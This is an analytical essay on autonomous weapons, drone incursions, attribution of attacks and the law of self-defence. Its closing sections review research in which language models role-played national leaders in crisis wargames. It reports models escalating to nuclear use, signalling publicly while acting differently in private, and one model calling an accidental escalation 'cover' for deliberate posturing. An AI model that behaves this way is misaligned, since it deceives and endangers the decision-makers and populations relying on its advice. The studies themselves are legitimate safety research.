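*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a RAND wargame in which machines did much of the fighting. In the scenario, China was the dominant power in its region while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance it, and every side had AI and autonomous systems. In the RAND interview *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong said the question behind the game was whether conflicts can escalate at machine speed if armies make decisions at machine speed.

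In the wargame, RAND reports, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Wong said the machines escalated in ways that people did not expect and could not manage. Players could choose how much autonomy their systems had, and they changed the settings to show resolve. Giving a weapon more freedom to fire became a threat in itself, much as raising an alert is today. This is a reason to doubt that armies will give their machines less autonomy when tension rises.

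The team had also wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anyone caring much. At first the fighting involved only machines, but then people died. "It was a different game after that," Wong said. This agrees with Lin-Greenberg's finding that deaths matter much more than lost aircraft, and it suggests that restraint over drone losses lasts only as long as no one is killed.

RAND's exploratory study used a single game and had no comparison group in which people made all the decisions, so nobody can say how much of the escalation the machines caused. The game shows how speed could carry a conflict further than its players wanted, but not how likely that is. It does not contradict the CSIS result, because CSIS tested how people react to a rival's AI, while RAND let the machines act.

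### How machines get it wrong

The border scenario began with jamming, one of several ways to mislead a machine. Spoofing goes further by feeding it false data, such as a fake satellite signal that makes a drone compute the wrong position. An enemy can use spoofing to protect itself, but a third party could also use it to start a fight between two others. Jamming and spoofing can disturb many drones at once, and drones with the same software may all make the same mistake, whereas the mistakes of tired pilots vary.

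Automated systems can also fail in conditions their designers did not expect. On 25 February 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer had run for about 100 hours without a restart, and a rounding error in its clock had grown to about a third of a second. A Scud covers more than 500 metres in that time, so the radar searched the wrong area. Jeffrey Ding writes in *Machine Failing* (2024) that specialists knew about the fault and had already written a correction, but gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long. Ding blames the gap between the soldiers who used the system and the contractors who wrote its software.

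War constantly produces conditions that software wasn't trained on, because an enemy changes its methods to defeat whatever the software has learned. There is almost no data on the rarest events. Horowitz notes that developers would have to use simulated launches to train a program that warns of nuclear attack.

The best-documented cases of mistaken identity involve the Patriot missile system. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery's crew fired under rules for self-defence (The Cove, an Australian Army website), killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. About ten days later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile, killing its pilot, Lieutenant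 Nathan White.

Patriot units fired 11 times in the campaign, nine times at real missiles and twice at friendly aircraft. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, asked why the batteries were shooting at aircraft at all, since the coalition controlled the skies and almost any aircraft had to be its own. He said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that if the system could not tell a plane from a missile, it needed much stricter rules for opening fire.

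People were involved in both shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars*, published by CNAS, John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, blamed a complex mix of human and machine failures. He argued that if a crew lacks training, an automated system becomes "a de facto fully automated system", and called the zone between manual control and reliable automation a "dangerous middle ground". According to Breaking Defense, the Army tightened human control after one of its batteries destroyed the British Tornado, but another battery still shot down the F/A-18. Nominal human control did not give operators the time or knowledge to overrule the machine.

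Mistaken identity has also cost lives around the war in Ukraine. On 25 December 2024 an Azerbaijani airliner was hit as it approached Grozny in southern Russia, where air defences were fighting off Ukrainian drones. It flew on across the Caspian Sea and crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. In October 2025 President Vladimir Putin acknowledged that two Russian missiles had exploded near the plane. Nothing published shows that software chose the target, so the case is better evidence of the dangers of air defence during a drone raid than of the dangers of delegation. More automation would make such errors less likely if it recognised airliners better than a hurried crew does, but more likely if it only fired sooner.

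### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare. Suppose a system watches 100,000 objects, of which 1 in 1,000 is a real attack, and it correctly identifies 99 per cent of attacks and 99 per cent of everything else.

- Of the 100 real attacks, it reports 99.
- Of the 99,900 harmless tracks, it wrongly reports 1 per cent, or 999.
- It therefore gives 1,098 alarms, of which 99 are real. That is about 9 per cent.

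In general, if r is the share of tracks that are real attacks, s the share of attacks the system detects and f the share of harmless tracks it wrongly reports, the chance that an alarm is real is:

rs / (rs + (1 − r)f)

How often the detector's alarms are right depends heavily on r, the share of tracks that are attacks. If one track in ten is an attack, 92 per cent of the alarms are right, and if half are attacks, 99 per cent are. A system that has proved reliable during nightly raids can therefore produce mostly false alarms on a quiet border, even with the same code.

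In the Iraq war, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Iraq made nine missile attacks of the kind Patriot was there to stop, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. Friendly flights outnumbered attacks by more than 4,000 to one. Two of Patriot's 11 launches, or 18 per cent, were at friendly aircraft, even though this amounted to only two mistakes in 41,000 flights. The per-flight rate makes the system look somewhat more accurate than it was, since many flights never came within range of a Patriot.

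A second check helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. If a different sensor, also 99 per cent accurate, has to confirm each of the 1,098 alarms, about 98 real and 10 false alarms remain, and the share of real alarms rises from 9 to 91 per cent. The second sensor adds little if the same jamming or bad weather causes errors in both.

### Do people catch the errors?

Armies mostly rely on a person for the second check, so it matters how often that person simply accepts the machine's answer. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, based on features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds they did ten timed rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds and part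 of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had finished its training.

Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. After advice from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent among those with some, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate what they know. On this reading, people who know nothing about AI distrust it, those who know a little trust it too readily, and experts check its advice. Participants also switched more often in the harder rounds, which is a bad sign for combat.

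These differences are modest, and the advice was sometimes right. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so switching to the advised answer was often sensible. Also, no lives depended on the participants' answers.

In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the first study. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9 per cent. Counting only the trials in which the advice was wrong, and adjusting for differences such as practice scores, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent. The cadets also switched answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training.

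Training may explain the gap, but the study can't prove it. The cadets volunteered and took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians, when people were more used to AI.

Both groups far more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice from the AI, cadets in 44 per cent of trials and civilians in 45 per cent. Some may have been confident in their first answer, but rejecting correct advice can be just as deadly. In 1988 the crew of the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. Ding lists the incident among disasters that flawed software development helped to cause. Both accounts could be right if the system identified the plane correctly but presented the information badly.

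Suppose an officer as careful as the cadets checks every alarm in the base-rate example, accepting about 8 per cent of the false ones and confirming all the real ones. About 83 of the 999 false alarms would get through, alongside 99 real ones, so only 54 per cent of the approved shots would be at real attacks. With an officer as trusting as the civilians, the figure would be 35 per cent. Human checking removes most of the false alarms in this example, but enough remain to start a serious incident.

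### Time to think and orders to wait

Horowitz, who warned about speed, also gives the strongest reasons to doubt that machines will cause runaway escalation. Software that recognises a launch sooner gives leaders more time to decide. If a missile takes ten minutes to arrive and analysts need six to confirm it, a leader has four minutes to decide. Software that cuts confirmation to two minutes leaves eight. Better warning also makes being hit first less disastrous, so a government has less reason to strike first. This works only if the alarm is trustworthy and the leader keeps the time saved, but an army may prefer to use that time to fire sooner.

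Machines can also follow orders to hold fire. An uncrewed radar has no crew at risk, so its owner can let the enemy shoot first and accept the loss of some equipment. By contrast, the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado thought a missile was heading toward them and had only moments to act. In the border scenario, the exchange would have ended with a single lost drone if East's rules had called for reporting the radar instead of attacking it.

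But somebody has to choose that setting in advance, and commanders who fear a sudden attack will be tempted to loosen it. Laird adds that a weapon programmed to exploit every opening could advance when an enemy pauses, even if the pause was meant as an offer to talk.

Horowitz's third point is that militaries want weapons that work, and leaders dislike limiting their own choices about escalation. The Belfer Center at Harvard expects senior American policymakers to limit autonomous weapons in a confrontation over Taiwan for this reason. Political decisions also remain slow. After the seven minutes on the border, two governments would still have to decide whether to go to war over seven deaths, and states have often chosen not to go to war over more deaths than that.

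These arguments are not equally strong before and during a war. Before a war, real attacks are rare, so most alarms are false, and one automatic shot can start the conflict. But few weapons are likely to be allowed to fire by themselves, and leaders can usually take hours or days to respond. The danger is greatest in the last days of a crisis, when each side expects an attack and gives its machines more freedom to act on their own.

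In a war like the one in Ukraine, most objects approaching from the enemy's side are hostile, and one more exchange of fire between drones changes little. Automation there mainly increases the rate of killing, and that added speed is a poor reason to expect a wider war. Automation matters more when the two sides try to stop fighting. A drone that has no link to its operator when a ceasefire begins can't be recalled and will continue its attack. If the other side's weapons return fire automatically, the truce may fail before either government has decided to break it.

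Drones reach the borders of countries next to a war in wartime numbers, but hardly any of them are attacks on those countries. Romania's defence ministry saw no sign of intent when Russian drones entered its airspace earlier in 2026. Software could have correctly identified each of those drones as Russian, armed and approaching, and still have been wrong every time if its rules treated such a drone as an attack on Romania. Shooting down the drone would do little harm, but an automatic strike on its launch site could bring a NATO member into the war.

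## Working out who attacked and whether they meant to

When a drone comes down on a country's territory, the government has to find out who sent it before it can respond sensibly. It usually also wants to know whether the sender meant to. This work, called attribution, involves three questions:

- Whose machine was it?
- Did anyone in authority order what it did?
- Did the machine do what its operators had told it to do?

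One state can launch a weapon and another can cause it to hit the wrong target. In March 2026 a Ukrainian drone hit the chimney of a power station at Auvere in Estonia. Ukraine had apparently sent it to attack a Russian port, and Russian jamming had probably pushed it off course.

### What evidence autonomy removes

| Question | Useful evidence | What is left if the drone has no radio link |
|---|---|---|
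| Whose machine was it? | Wreckage, serial numbers, radar tracks back to the launch site | Nearly all of it |
| Did anyone order the act? | Intercepted orders and control signals, operator logs, mission files | Mission files, and any orders that spies intercept before launch |
| Did it do what it was told? | Control signals, video, flight data stored on board, records of jamming | Stored flight data, if the computer survives, and records of jamming |

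Wreckage and radar tracks mainly identify a drone's owner, and they do so whether a pilot or a program flew it, so autonomy does little to hide who owned it.

A drone's radio link helps establish what its operators ordered and whether it followed their orders. A listening post can pick up the control signal, locate the operator and record whether anyone was steering when the drone crossed a border. The army that launched the drone also has the video and logs. A drone that cuts its link produces none of this evidence. After the reported "Terminator mode" test, even the team that launched the drones had to fly back to see what they had hit. According to Small Wars Journal, an army can't properly review an attack without such records. A government that doesn't know what its own drone did may deny an attack in good faith.

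A drone that finds its own way also creates some evidence, because it has to carry its instructions, as the Zaporizhzhia drones reportedly did. An army can hide these instructions by encrypting them. They are also weaker evidence for outsiders than a radio signal, because any country with a receiver in range can record a signal, but only the state that holds the wreckage, usually the one making the accusation, can read the instructions.

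### Whose machine was it?

On 15 November 2022, while Russia was firing scores of missiles at Ukraine, an explosion killed two workers at a grain-drying plant in Przewodów, a Polish village six kilometres from the Ukrainian border. Zelenskyy and early news reports blamed Russia. The next day Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, said the missile was an old Soviet-made S-300 and Ukraine's air defences had very probably fired it, according to SBS's *Deadly missile that hit Poland likely came from Ukraine's air defences*.

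The wreckage alone could not show who fired the missile, because both armies use the S-300. US President Joe Biden said the flight path made a launch from Russia unlikely. Polish investigators put the missile's range at 75 to 90 kilometres, according to The Kyiv Independent (2023), and Russia's launchers were farther away than that. In September 2023 Poland's justice minister announced an "unequivocal" expert opinion that the missile was Ukrainian, according to The Moscow Times (2023). Ukraine had not cooperated with the investigation.

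The allies had a good answer within a day, though the official finding took ten months. The early answer mattered more because it came before anyone had to decide whether Russia had attacked NATO. But an S-300 flies high enough for radars in several countries to follow it, while a small drone flying low may leave no track.

Investigators in Denmark could not even establish that there had been a drone. Copenhagen Airport suspended flights on 22 September 2025 after people reported objects in its airspace. The next day, police spoke of "a capable operator", according to TimesLIVE's *Drones that shut Copenhagen Airport flown by ‘capable operator’, Danish police say* (2025). Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen called the incident the most serious attack on Denmark's critical infrastructure so far, but did not directly blame anyone. Russia denied involvement. Nine months later, police closed the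 case without a suspect and said they could neither confirm nor rule out drones, according to Jeppesen and Rasmussen's *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown* (2026).

Danish Defence Command's review, *Resume af evaluering af Forsvarets indsats ifm. luftobservationer* (2026), helps to explain the confusion. Units sent in nearly 200 reports of flying objects between 22 September and 6 October. Some very probably did not concern drones, and one object may have been a glider. In several other cases, soldiers' observations and technical data indicated drones. At the Borris training area, soldiers fired 43 shots at an object that witnesses estimated was 150 to 200 metres up. The review found no relevant air traffic there at the time, so the soldiers probably hadn't fired at a crewed aircraft, but it did not identify the object.

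Reports increased as the armed forces put more people on watch, and nobody clearly knew how many drones normally flew over the bases. Until 29 September, every report carried the heading "drone incident", whether or not anyone had verified a drone. In a peaceful country, where real intrusions are rare, much of an apparent wave of attacks can be extra reports from people watching more closely.

### Did anyone order it?

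Drones entered Poland on the night of 9 September 2025. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said there were 21, most of them from Belarus. Polish and Dutch aircraft shot down at least three, and nobody was hurt. Polish authorities and several news organisations identified the wreckage as Russian, probably Gerbera drones, which can carry explosives or serve as decoys (Liang (2025), in *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*). Russian officials denied targeting Poland and implied that their drones could not fly that far.

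It was harder to tell whether Moscow had ordered the incursion. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said that Polish and NATO air forces believed the drones had been deliberately aimed at Poland, according to EBU Spotlight's *Disinformation floods social media as Russian drones invade Polish airspace*. Western officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine (2025) that this was unclear, and NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said two days after the incursion that the alliance was still assessing it. The chief of the Belarusian general staff blamed jamming by both Russia and Ukraine. In Polskie Radio's *Experts debunk false claims about drones over Poland* (2025), a Polish defence analyst rejected the idea that Ukrainian jamming was responsible.

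Most of the physical evidence fits either an accident or a deliberate incursion. The first wreckage that prosecutors examined held no explosives. A Gerbera drone meant to distract Ukrainian air defences could stray into Poland unarmed, but a government that wanted to test NATO without killing anyone would also choose unarmed drones. Unrelated faults would be very unlikely to send so many drones into one country on one night, but jamming can push a whole group off course together.

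Poland has published little that would settle the question. In March 2026 the defence ministry told parliament that it had collected wreckage at 24 sites and that its detailed analysis was classified. In April the justice ministry said the criminal investigations were still open, and it released no findings. According to TVP Info, the Ukrainian investigative group InformNapalm claims that Russia, with help from Belarus, was testing ways to cut the supply routes for Western weapons. That would be a plausible motive, but a group in a country at war with Russia has an interest in reaching that conclusion.

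Even the damage done by Poland and its allies was hard to explain, though the pilots, weapon and orders were all their own. At first, people blamed a Russian drone for wrecking a house in the village of Wyryki. A week later, Polish security sources told a newspaper that a missile from an F-16 had fallen on the house without exploding. Hromadske's *Poland closes probe into F-35 missile that hit house* (2026) reported the prosecutors' final conclusion that a different type of missile, from an F-35, had exploded on the building.

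NATO responded without waiting to learn what Moscow had intended. Poland requested consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which any member can do when it believes its security is threatened. On 12 September Rutte announced Eastern Sentry, an operation to strengthen air defence along the eastern flank. He said Russia had violated NATO airspace whether or not it meant to, according to DW.

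This approach becomes harder to sustain as incidents accumulate. On 20 November 2026 three more objects entered Poland during a Russian attack on Ukraine. The defence minister said they were probably two missiles and a drone (The Moscow Times' *Poland Condemns Russian 'Provocation' After 3 Airspace Violations* (2026)). Three days later a regional governor spoke of one cruise missile and two jet-powered drones (Popa's *Consiliul NATO caută măsuri concrete* (2026)). Tusk called the incident an intentional provocation, pointing to Western military exercises nearby, and the Kremlin denied it. Rutte's office has reportedly asked members to request Article 4 consultations less often, for fear that frequent use will make them meaningless (Kommersant's *Rapporteur* (2026), relaying a Brussels newsletter).

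### Did it do what it was told?

The Ukrainian drones that strayed into northern Europe in 2026 raise a different problem, because few officials there suspected Ukraine of aiming at its neighbours. Several governments confirmed the origin. Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026) lists the main cases:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Official account |
|---|---|---|
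| 23 March | A drone crashed in Lithuania, about 30 km from Belarus | The prime minister confirmed that it was Ukrainian and linked it to an operation against Russia |
| 25 March | Drones hit the Auvere power station in Estonia and crashed in Latvia | Officials stressed that the drones had come from Russia |
| 29 March | Two drones came down in south-eastern Finland | Finland confirmed that they were Ukrainian, and Ukraine apologised |
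| 7 May | Two drones entered Latvia, and one hit an empty oil tank in Rēzekne | Latvia summoned Russia's envoy; Ukraine blamed Russian jamming |

*The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026), from the Polish state research institute OSW, argues that the drone in Lithuania was heading for the Russian oil terminal at Primorsk and that Russian electronic warfare diverted it. The cause of the diversion is an inference, but a good one, because Russia jams heavily around such targets and only a small number of the hundreds of drones sent towards north-western Russia have strayed.

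Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, went further and said that Russia had deliberately diverted the drones that entered Latvia. Russia very likely did turn them away from their targets on purpose, but that doesn't mean it chose where they would end up. Jamming can leave a drone lost, while spoofing could in principle steer it towards a chosen country. To tell the two apart, investigators would need the drone's stored navigation data or recordings of the signals it received.

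Even a stray drone from a friendly state can have serious political effects. Latvia's defence minister and then its prime minister resigned in May, after critics attacked the government for letting stray drones fly almost 50 kilometres into the country. Russian pro-war channels claimed that the Baltic states secretly let Ukraine use their airspace. Nobody has independently confirmed this, and Latvia denies it. But if the Russian government believed the claim, it could treat a navigation error as proof that NATO members had joined the war.

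The strays also make later intruders harder to identify, since a drone arriving from Russia or Belarus may now be Russian or Ukrainian. In September 2026 NATO jets shot down a drone over Lithuania for the first time. It had most probably entered from Belarus, stayed for about half an hour and carried an explosive device, but the authorities declined to say whose it was (ABC News, *NATO jets shoot down drone over Lithuania*, 2026). On 27 November Latvia sent up an interceptor drone, which returned to its launch site, and the military did not say where the intruder came from (Cole, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*, 2026). A government can remove the danger without knowing whose drone it is, but it needs to know that before it can punish anyone.

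### The claimed attack on Putin's residence

On 29 December 2025 Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Ukraine had launched drones at one of Putin's state residences in the Novgorod region, north-west of Moscow. Zelenskyy called the claim a fabrication meant to undermine peace talks (Hallam, Hubenko and Tamsut, 2025, *Russia says Ukraine attacked Putin's residence, Kyiv denies*). Ukraine was sending drones into Russia almost every night, so the dispute was mostly about the target.

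Russia was slow to provide evidence. On 30 December the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said he did not think there should be any, and could not say whether the drones had left debris (Institute for the Study of War, 2025). The defence ministry then published a map of flight paths for 91 drones. It said air defences had shot down 49 over the Bryansk region, which borders Ukraine, one over Smolensk and 41 over Novgorod (The Geopost). By that count, more than half of the drones never came within several hundred kilometres of the residence, and their routes up to that point were consistent with many other targets.

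The CIA concluded that Ukraine had not targeted the residence. A US official said Ukrainian forces had been trying to hit a military site elsewhere in the Novgorod region. After The Wall Street Journal reported this, Russia said it had recovered flight files from one of the drones, according to The Moscow Times (2026), and its military intelligence service gave the alleged evidence to US officials. On 4 January Trump, who had at first reacted with concern, said US officials had determined that Ukraine did not target the residence (Superville and Madhani (2026)).

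The flight files show why evidence held by only one side is weak. A genuine file could list the drone's coordinates, but Russia had the drone and a motive to alter the file, and it produced the file only after the American assessment had leaked. The United States could check the claim against its own sensors and its knowledge of Ukrainian plans. A small country without such sources would have had to choose which government to believe.

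Outsiders can't check the CIA's assessment either, because it is secret. It is still the more credible account, partly because Trump had no obvious interest in siding with Kyiv against a claim he had at first taken seriously.

### How much one incident reveals

Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that an incursion is a deliberate probe and a 70 per cent chance that the drones strayed. It then learns that the drones came in a group and flew deep into the country. It judges that a probe would look like this 80 per cent of the time and a stray 40 per cent. The chance that the incursion was deliberate is now:

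(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.24 / 0.52 = 46%

The evidence is twice as likely if the incident was a probe as if it was a stray, but the government should still think a stray slightly more likely, because a stray was much more likely before the evidence came in. A second incident of the same kind would raise the probability of a probe to 63 per cent if the two were independent. Often they aren't, because one jammer can cause a series of strays.

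If the planners of the probe copy the routes, numbers and drone types of real strays, both explanations make the observations equally likely, so the belief stays at 30 per cent. More incidents don't change it either, as long as each is a perfect copy. The government would have to look at something harder to copy, such as whether strays become more common without any rise in the number of drones launched near the border.

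The missing records matter in the same way. Suppose the owner of a drone that truly malfunctioned hands over convincing flight logs half the time, and a state running a probe never does. An observer who put the chance of a probe at 30 per cent should then raise it to 46 per cent if no logs arrive, because a probing state is twice as likely to provide none. If the drones fly autonomously and keep no logs, an innocent state loses its best means of clearing itself, and the lack of logs is no longer evidence either way.

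### "It malfunctioned"

An explanation that nobody can disprove can help end a crisis. Poland treated Przewodów as an accident, and Ukraine's apology to Finland let both governments treat the drones as a navigation problem. An attacker that has made a real mistake can back down without admitting guilt, especially if an incident hotline lets it explain quickly. Unlike remote-controlled restraint, this also works for the government that was attacked, which can accept the explanation without looking weak.

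A state can also blame technical faults to cover repeated testing. By sending a few unarmed drones across a border, it can learn which radars switch on, how long jets take to arrive and which allies object. If it can blame a fault each time, it faces few consequences. This excuse is less plausible for crewed aircraft. When three Russian MiG-31 fighters spent 12 minutes in Estonian airspace in September 2025, Moscow denied that they had left international airspace rather than blaming a fault.

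Doubt about an attack can also help the accuser, because an accusation can have diplomatic effects before anyone can check it. Russia made its claim about the residence during US-brokered peace talks, and according to Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov, Trump responded that he was glad he had not given Kyiv Tomahawk missiles.

Victims can limit abuse of the accident excuse by holding the sender responsible for the risk, whatever it intended. NATO's ambassadors did so in August 2026, after further incidents in Poland and Romania. They said Russia bore "full responsibility" and showed an "increasing tolerance for risk" (Dumitrescu, 2026, *NATO firmly condemns Russia for violating Romanian, Polish airspace*). This makes the excuse less useful to a state testing its neighbours, but it also penalises honest errors.

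### State responsibility and armed attack

International law makes it fairly easy to hold a state responsible for a drone and much harder to justify using force in return. The rules on responsibility are usually taken from articles that the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, completed in 2001. A state is responsible for conduct that breaches its obligations and that the law attributes to it. The law always attributes the conduct of armed forces to their state, even when soldiers exceed their authority or disobey instructions. It attributes a private group's conduct to a state if the group acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

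A software fault doesn't free a state from responsibility, because its soldiers launched the drone. The articles don't generally require intent either, though particular rules may. A state can plead force majeure, meaning an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control, and Ukraine might argue that Russian jamming qualifies. The plea fails if the state knowingly took the risk, and it becomes less convincing as more drones stray. A state that is responsible for a violation must stop the conduct and make amends, which can include a formal apology.

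All this assumes that the drone's owner is known. The Danish review notes that only states can violate sovereignty, so an unidentified drone is by default a matter for the police.

Article 51 of the UN Charter allows force in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and Article 5 of NATO's treaty, its mutual defence clause, uses the same term. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice reserved the term for the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects, and excluded frontier incidents. The United States has long rejected that distinction and holds that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence. On the Court's view, a few unarmed drones in a Polish field fall well short of an armed attack. A state may still shoot down a drone in its own airspace without calling the incursion an armed attack.

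Intent may also matter in deciding whether an incident counts as an armed attack. In 1987 a missile hit the Sea Isle City, a tanker under the US flag, in Kuwaiti waters, and the United States destroyed Iranian oil platforms in response. In 2003 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to prove that Iran fired the missile, and had not done so. It added that a missile launched from more than 100 kilometres away could not have been aimed at that particular ship, only programmed to hit some target in those waters. The Court also found that the incidents the United States listed, even taken together, did not amount to an armed attack on it.

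That reasoning matters for weapons that choose their own targets. A state could program drones to hit any tanker, release them over a busy sea, and then argue that it had attacked no country in particular. The argument would be much weaker for drones sent into Poland, because whatever they hit would be on Polish territory. Critics think the judgment sets too high a standard, and a government whose citizens had just died might not wait for proof that would satisfy a court.

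## AI advice to commanders and leaders

Once a government knows whose drone hit its territory, military planners usually prepare several possible responses, and a commander or minister compares them and picks one. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that answer and plan in words, can now write these options. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) gives the example of a staff officer at US European Command who enters data on Russian troop movements into a model and asks it for ways to deter Russia.

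Armed forces already have access to such models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) cites an AI platform that the US Department of War announced in December 2025, and a Washington Post report that Anthropic's model Claude was central to the American campaign in Iran. Jensen and colleagues warn that LLMs may shape the assessments and options given to the people making nuclear decisions, even where governments have promised to leave those decisions to humans.

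### How a list can settle a decision

Suppose a stray drone has killed two people in a border town. One list offers the minister a protest, extra air patrols or jamming of the launch site. Another offers extra patrols, jamming or a strike on the launch site. A minister who distrusts extremes and takes the middle option would order patrols from the first list and jamming from the second. The minister still makes the decision, but the second list leads to a more aggressive response. A careful officer can reject a bad recommendation, but would find it much harder to notice that a milder option is missing, especially at night and in a hurry.

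A forecast can have the same effect. In the example for Fearon's bargaining model, a state that holds half of a disputed territory has no reason to fight, because war is worth only 0.45 to it. If its software overstates its chance of winning by 0.1, war appears to be worth 0.55. The leader still gives the order to fight, but would not have given it with an accurate forecast.

A better forecast could prevent a war. In the illustrative figures for Russia in 2022, Russia's overconfidence ruled out any deal. If good advice had lowered its estimate of its chance of winning from 95% to 85%, it would have settled for 70% of what was in dispute, which is less than Ukraine would have conceded. AI advice could therefore raise or lower the threshold for war, depending on what AI systems tend to recommend.

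### The first wargames with language models

In an early experiment in 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five AI models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as the leaders of eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. According to Elbaum and Panter, every model escalated early on, and nobody found a pattern that predicted when. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, but most of the models produced a few violent or nuclear outliers.

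GPT-4-Base escalated more than the other models. It was the only one trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score a model's answers and developers train it to give answers that score highly. This suggests that ordinary safety training restrains models to some degree.

Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared LLMs with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario shifted their answers. Developers have replaced all of these models several times since, so the two studies provide little evidence of how current systems behave.

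### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play against each other. Each game was between two fictional nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, one with the better nuclear arsenal and the other with the larger army. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

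On every turn each model went through three phases:

1. It assessed the situation, the opponent's credibility and its own ability to forecast.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action and stated how confident it was.
3. It chose a public signal of what it meant to do and, separately, a private action, which did not have to match the signal.

Both models did this at the same time, without seeing each other's choices. The program then revealed both actions and updated a score for territory.

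The actions came from a 30-step version of Kahn's ladder. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the steps. Payne also gave each step a number, hidden from the models, to measure how far they climbed. These steps matter most for the results:

| Hidden number | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 100 | All-out conventional war |
| 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are "under consideration" |
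| 450 | Tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 725 | Several tactical nuclear strikes |
| 850 | Threaten major cities and demand surrender |
| 950 | Final warning before a strategic nuclear strike |
| 1000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

Payne also added accidents to the games. From step 125 upwards, an action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of turning into one that was one to three steps higher. Only the side that suffered the accident knew it was unintended. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games. A model could have explained publicly that the escalation was unintended, but some responses treated the accident as an opportunity instead. Claude wrote that its accident might "provide cover" for deliberate nuclear posturing. Before accepting a malfunction as an excuse, a government would want to know whether the other side's advisers treat accidents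 this way.

### Nuclear use and nuclear threats

Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 per cent. The figure seems to count every game in which a side reached step 450 or higher, but steps 850 and 950 are threats, not attacks. Payne also reports three occasions when a side made such a threat and nobody had yet used a nuclear weapon. Even if these were in three separate games and nobody used a nuclear weapon later in any of them, at least 17 of the 21 games, or 81 per cent, included nuclear use.

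Each model filled 14 of the 42 places in the tournament, because a model playing itself fills both. Converted from Payne's percentages into counts, the results are:

| Model | Reached 125 or higher | Reached 450 or higher | Reached 850 or higher | Reached 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 of 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 of 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 of 14 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

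Only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because accidents raised its choices of 950 and 725 to 1000, the level for full nuclear war. Claude repeatedly threatened cities but never attacked them. The models treated limited nuclear strikes as an ordinary tool but nearly always stopped short of destroying the other country.

Using nuclear weapons or making the gravest threats seldom made the opponent back down. In 28 cases a model reached 450 or higher and the game continued, and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn in only four. Eight of the 30 steps were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was to return forces to their starting positions, which made up about 7 per cent of choices.

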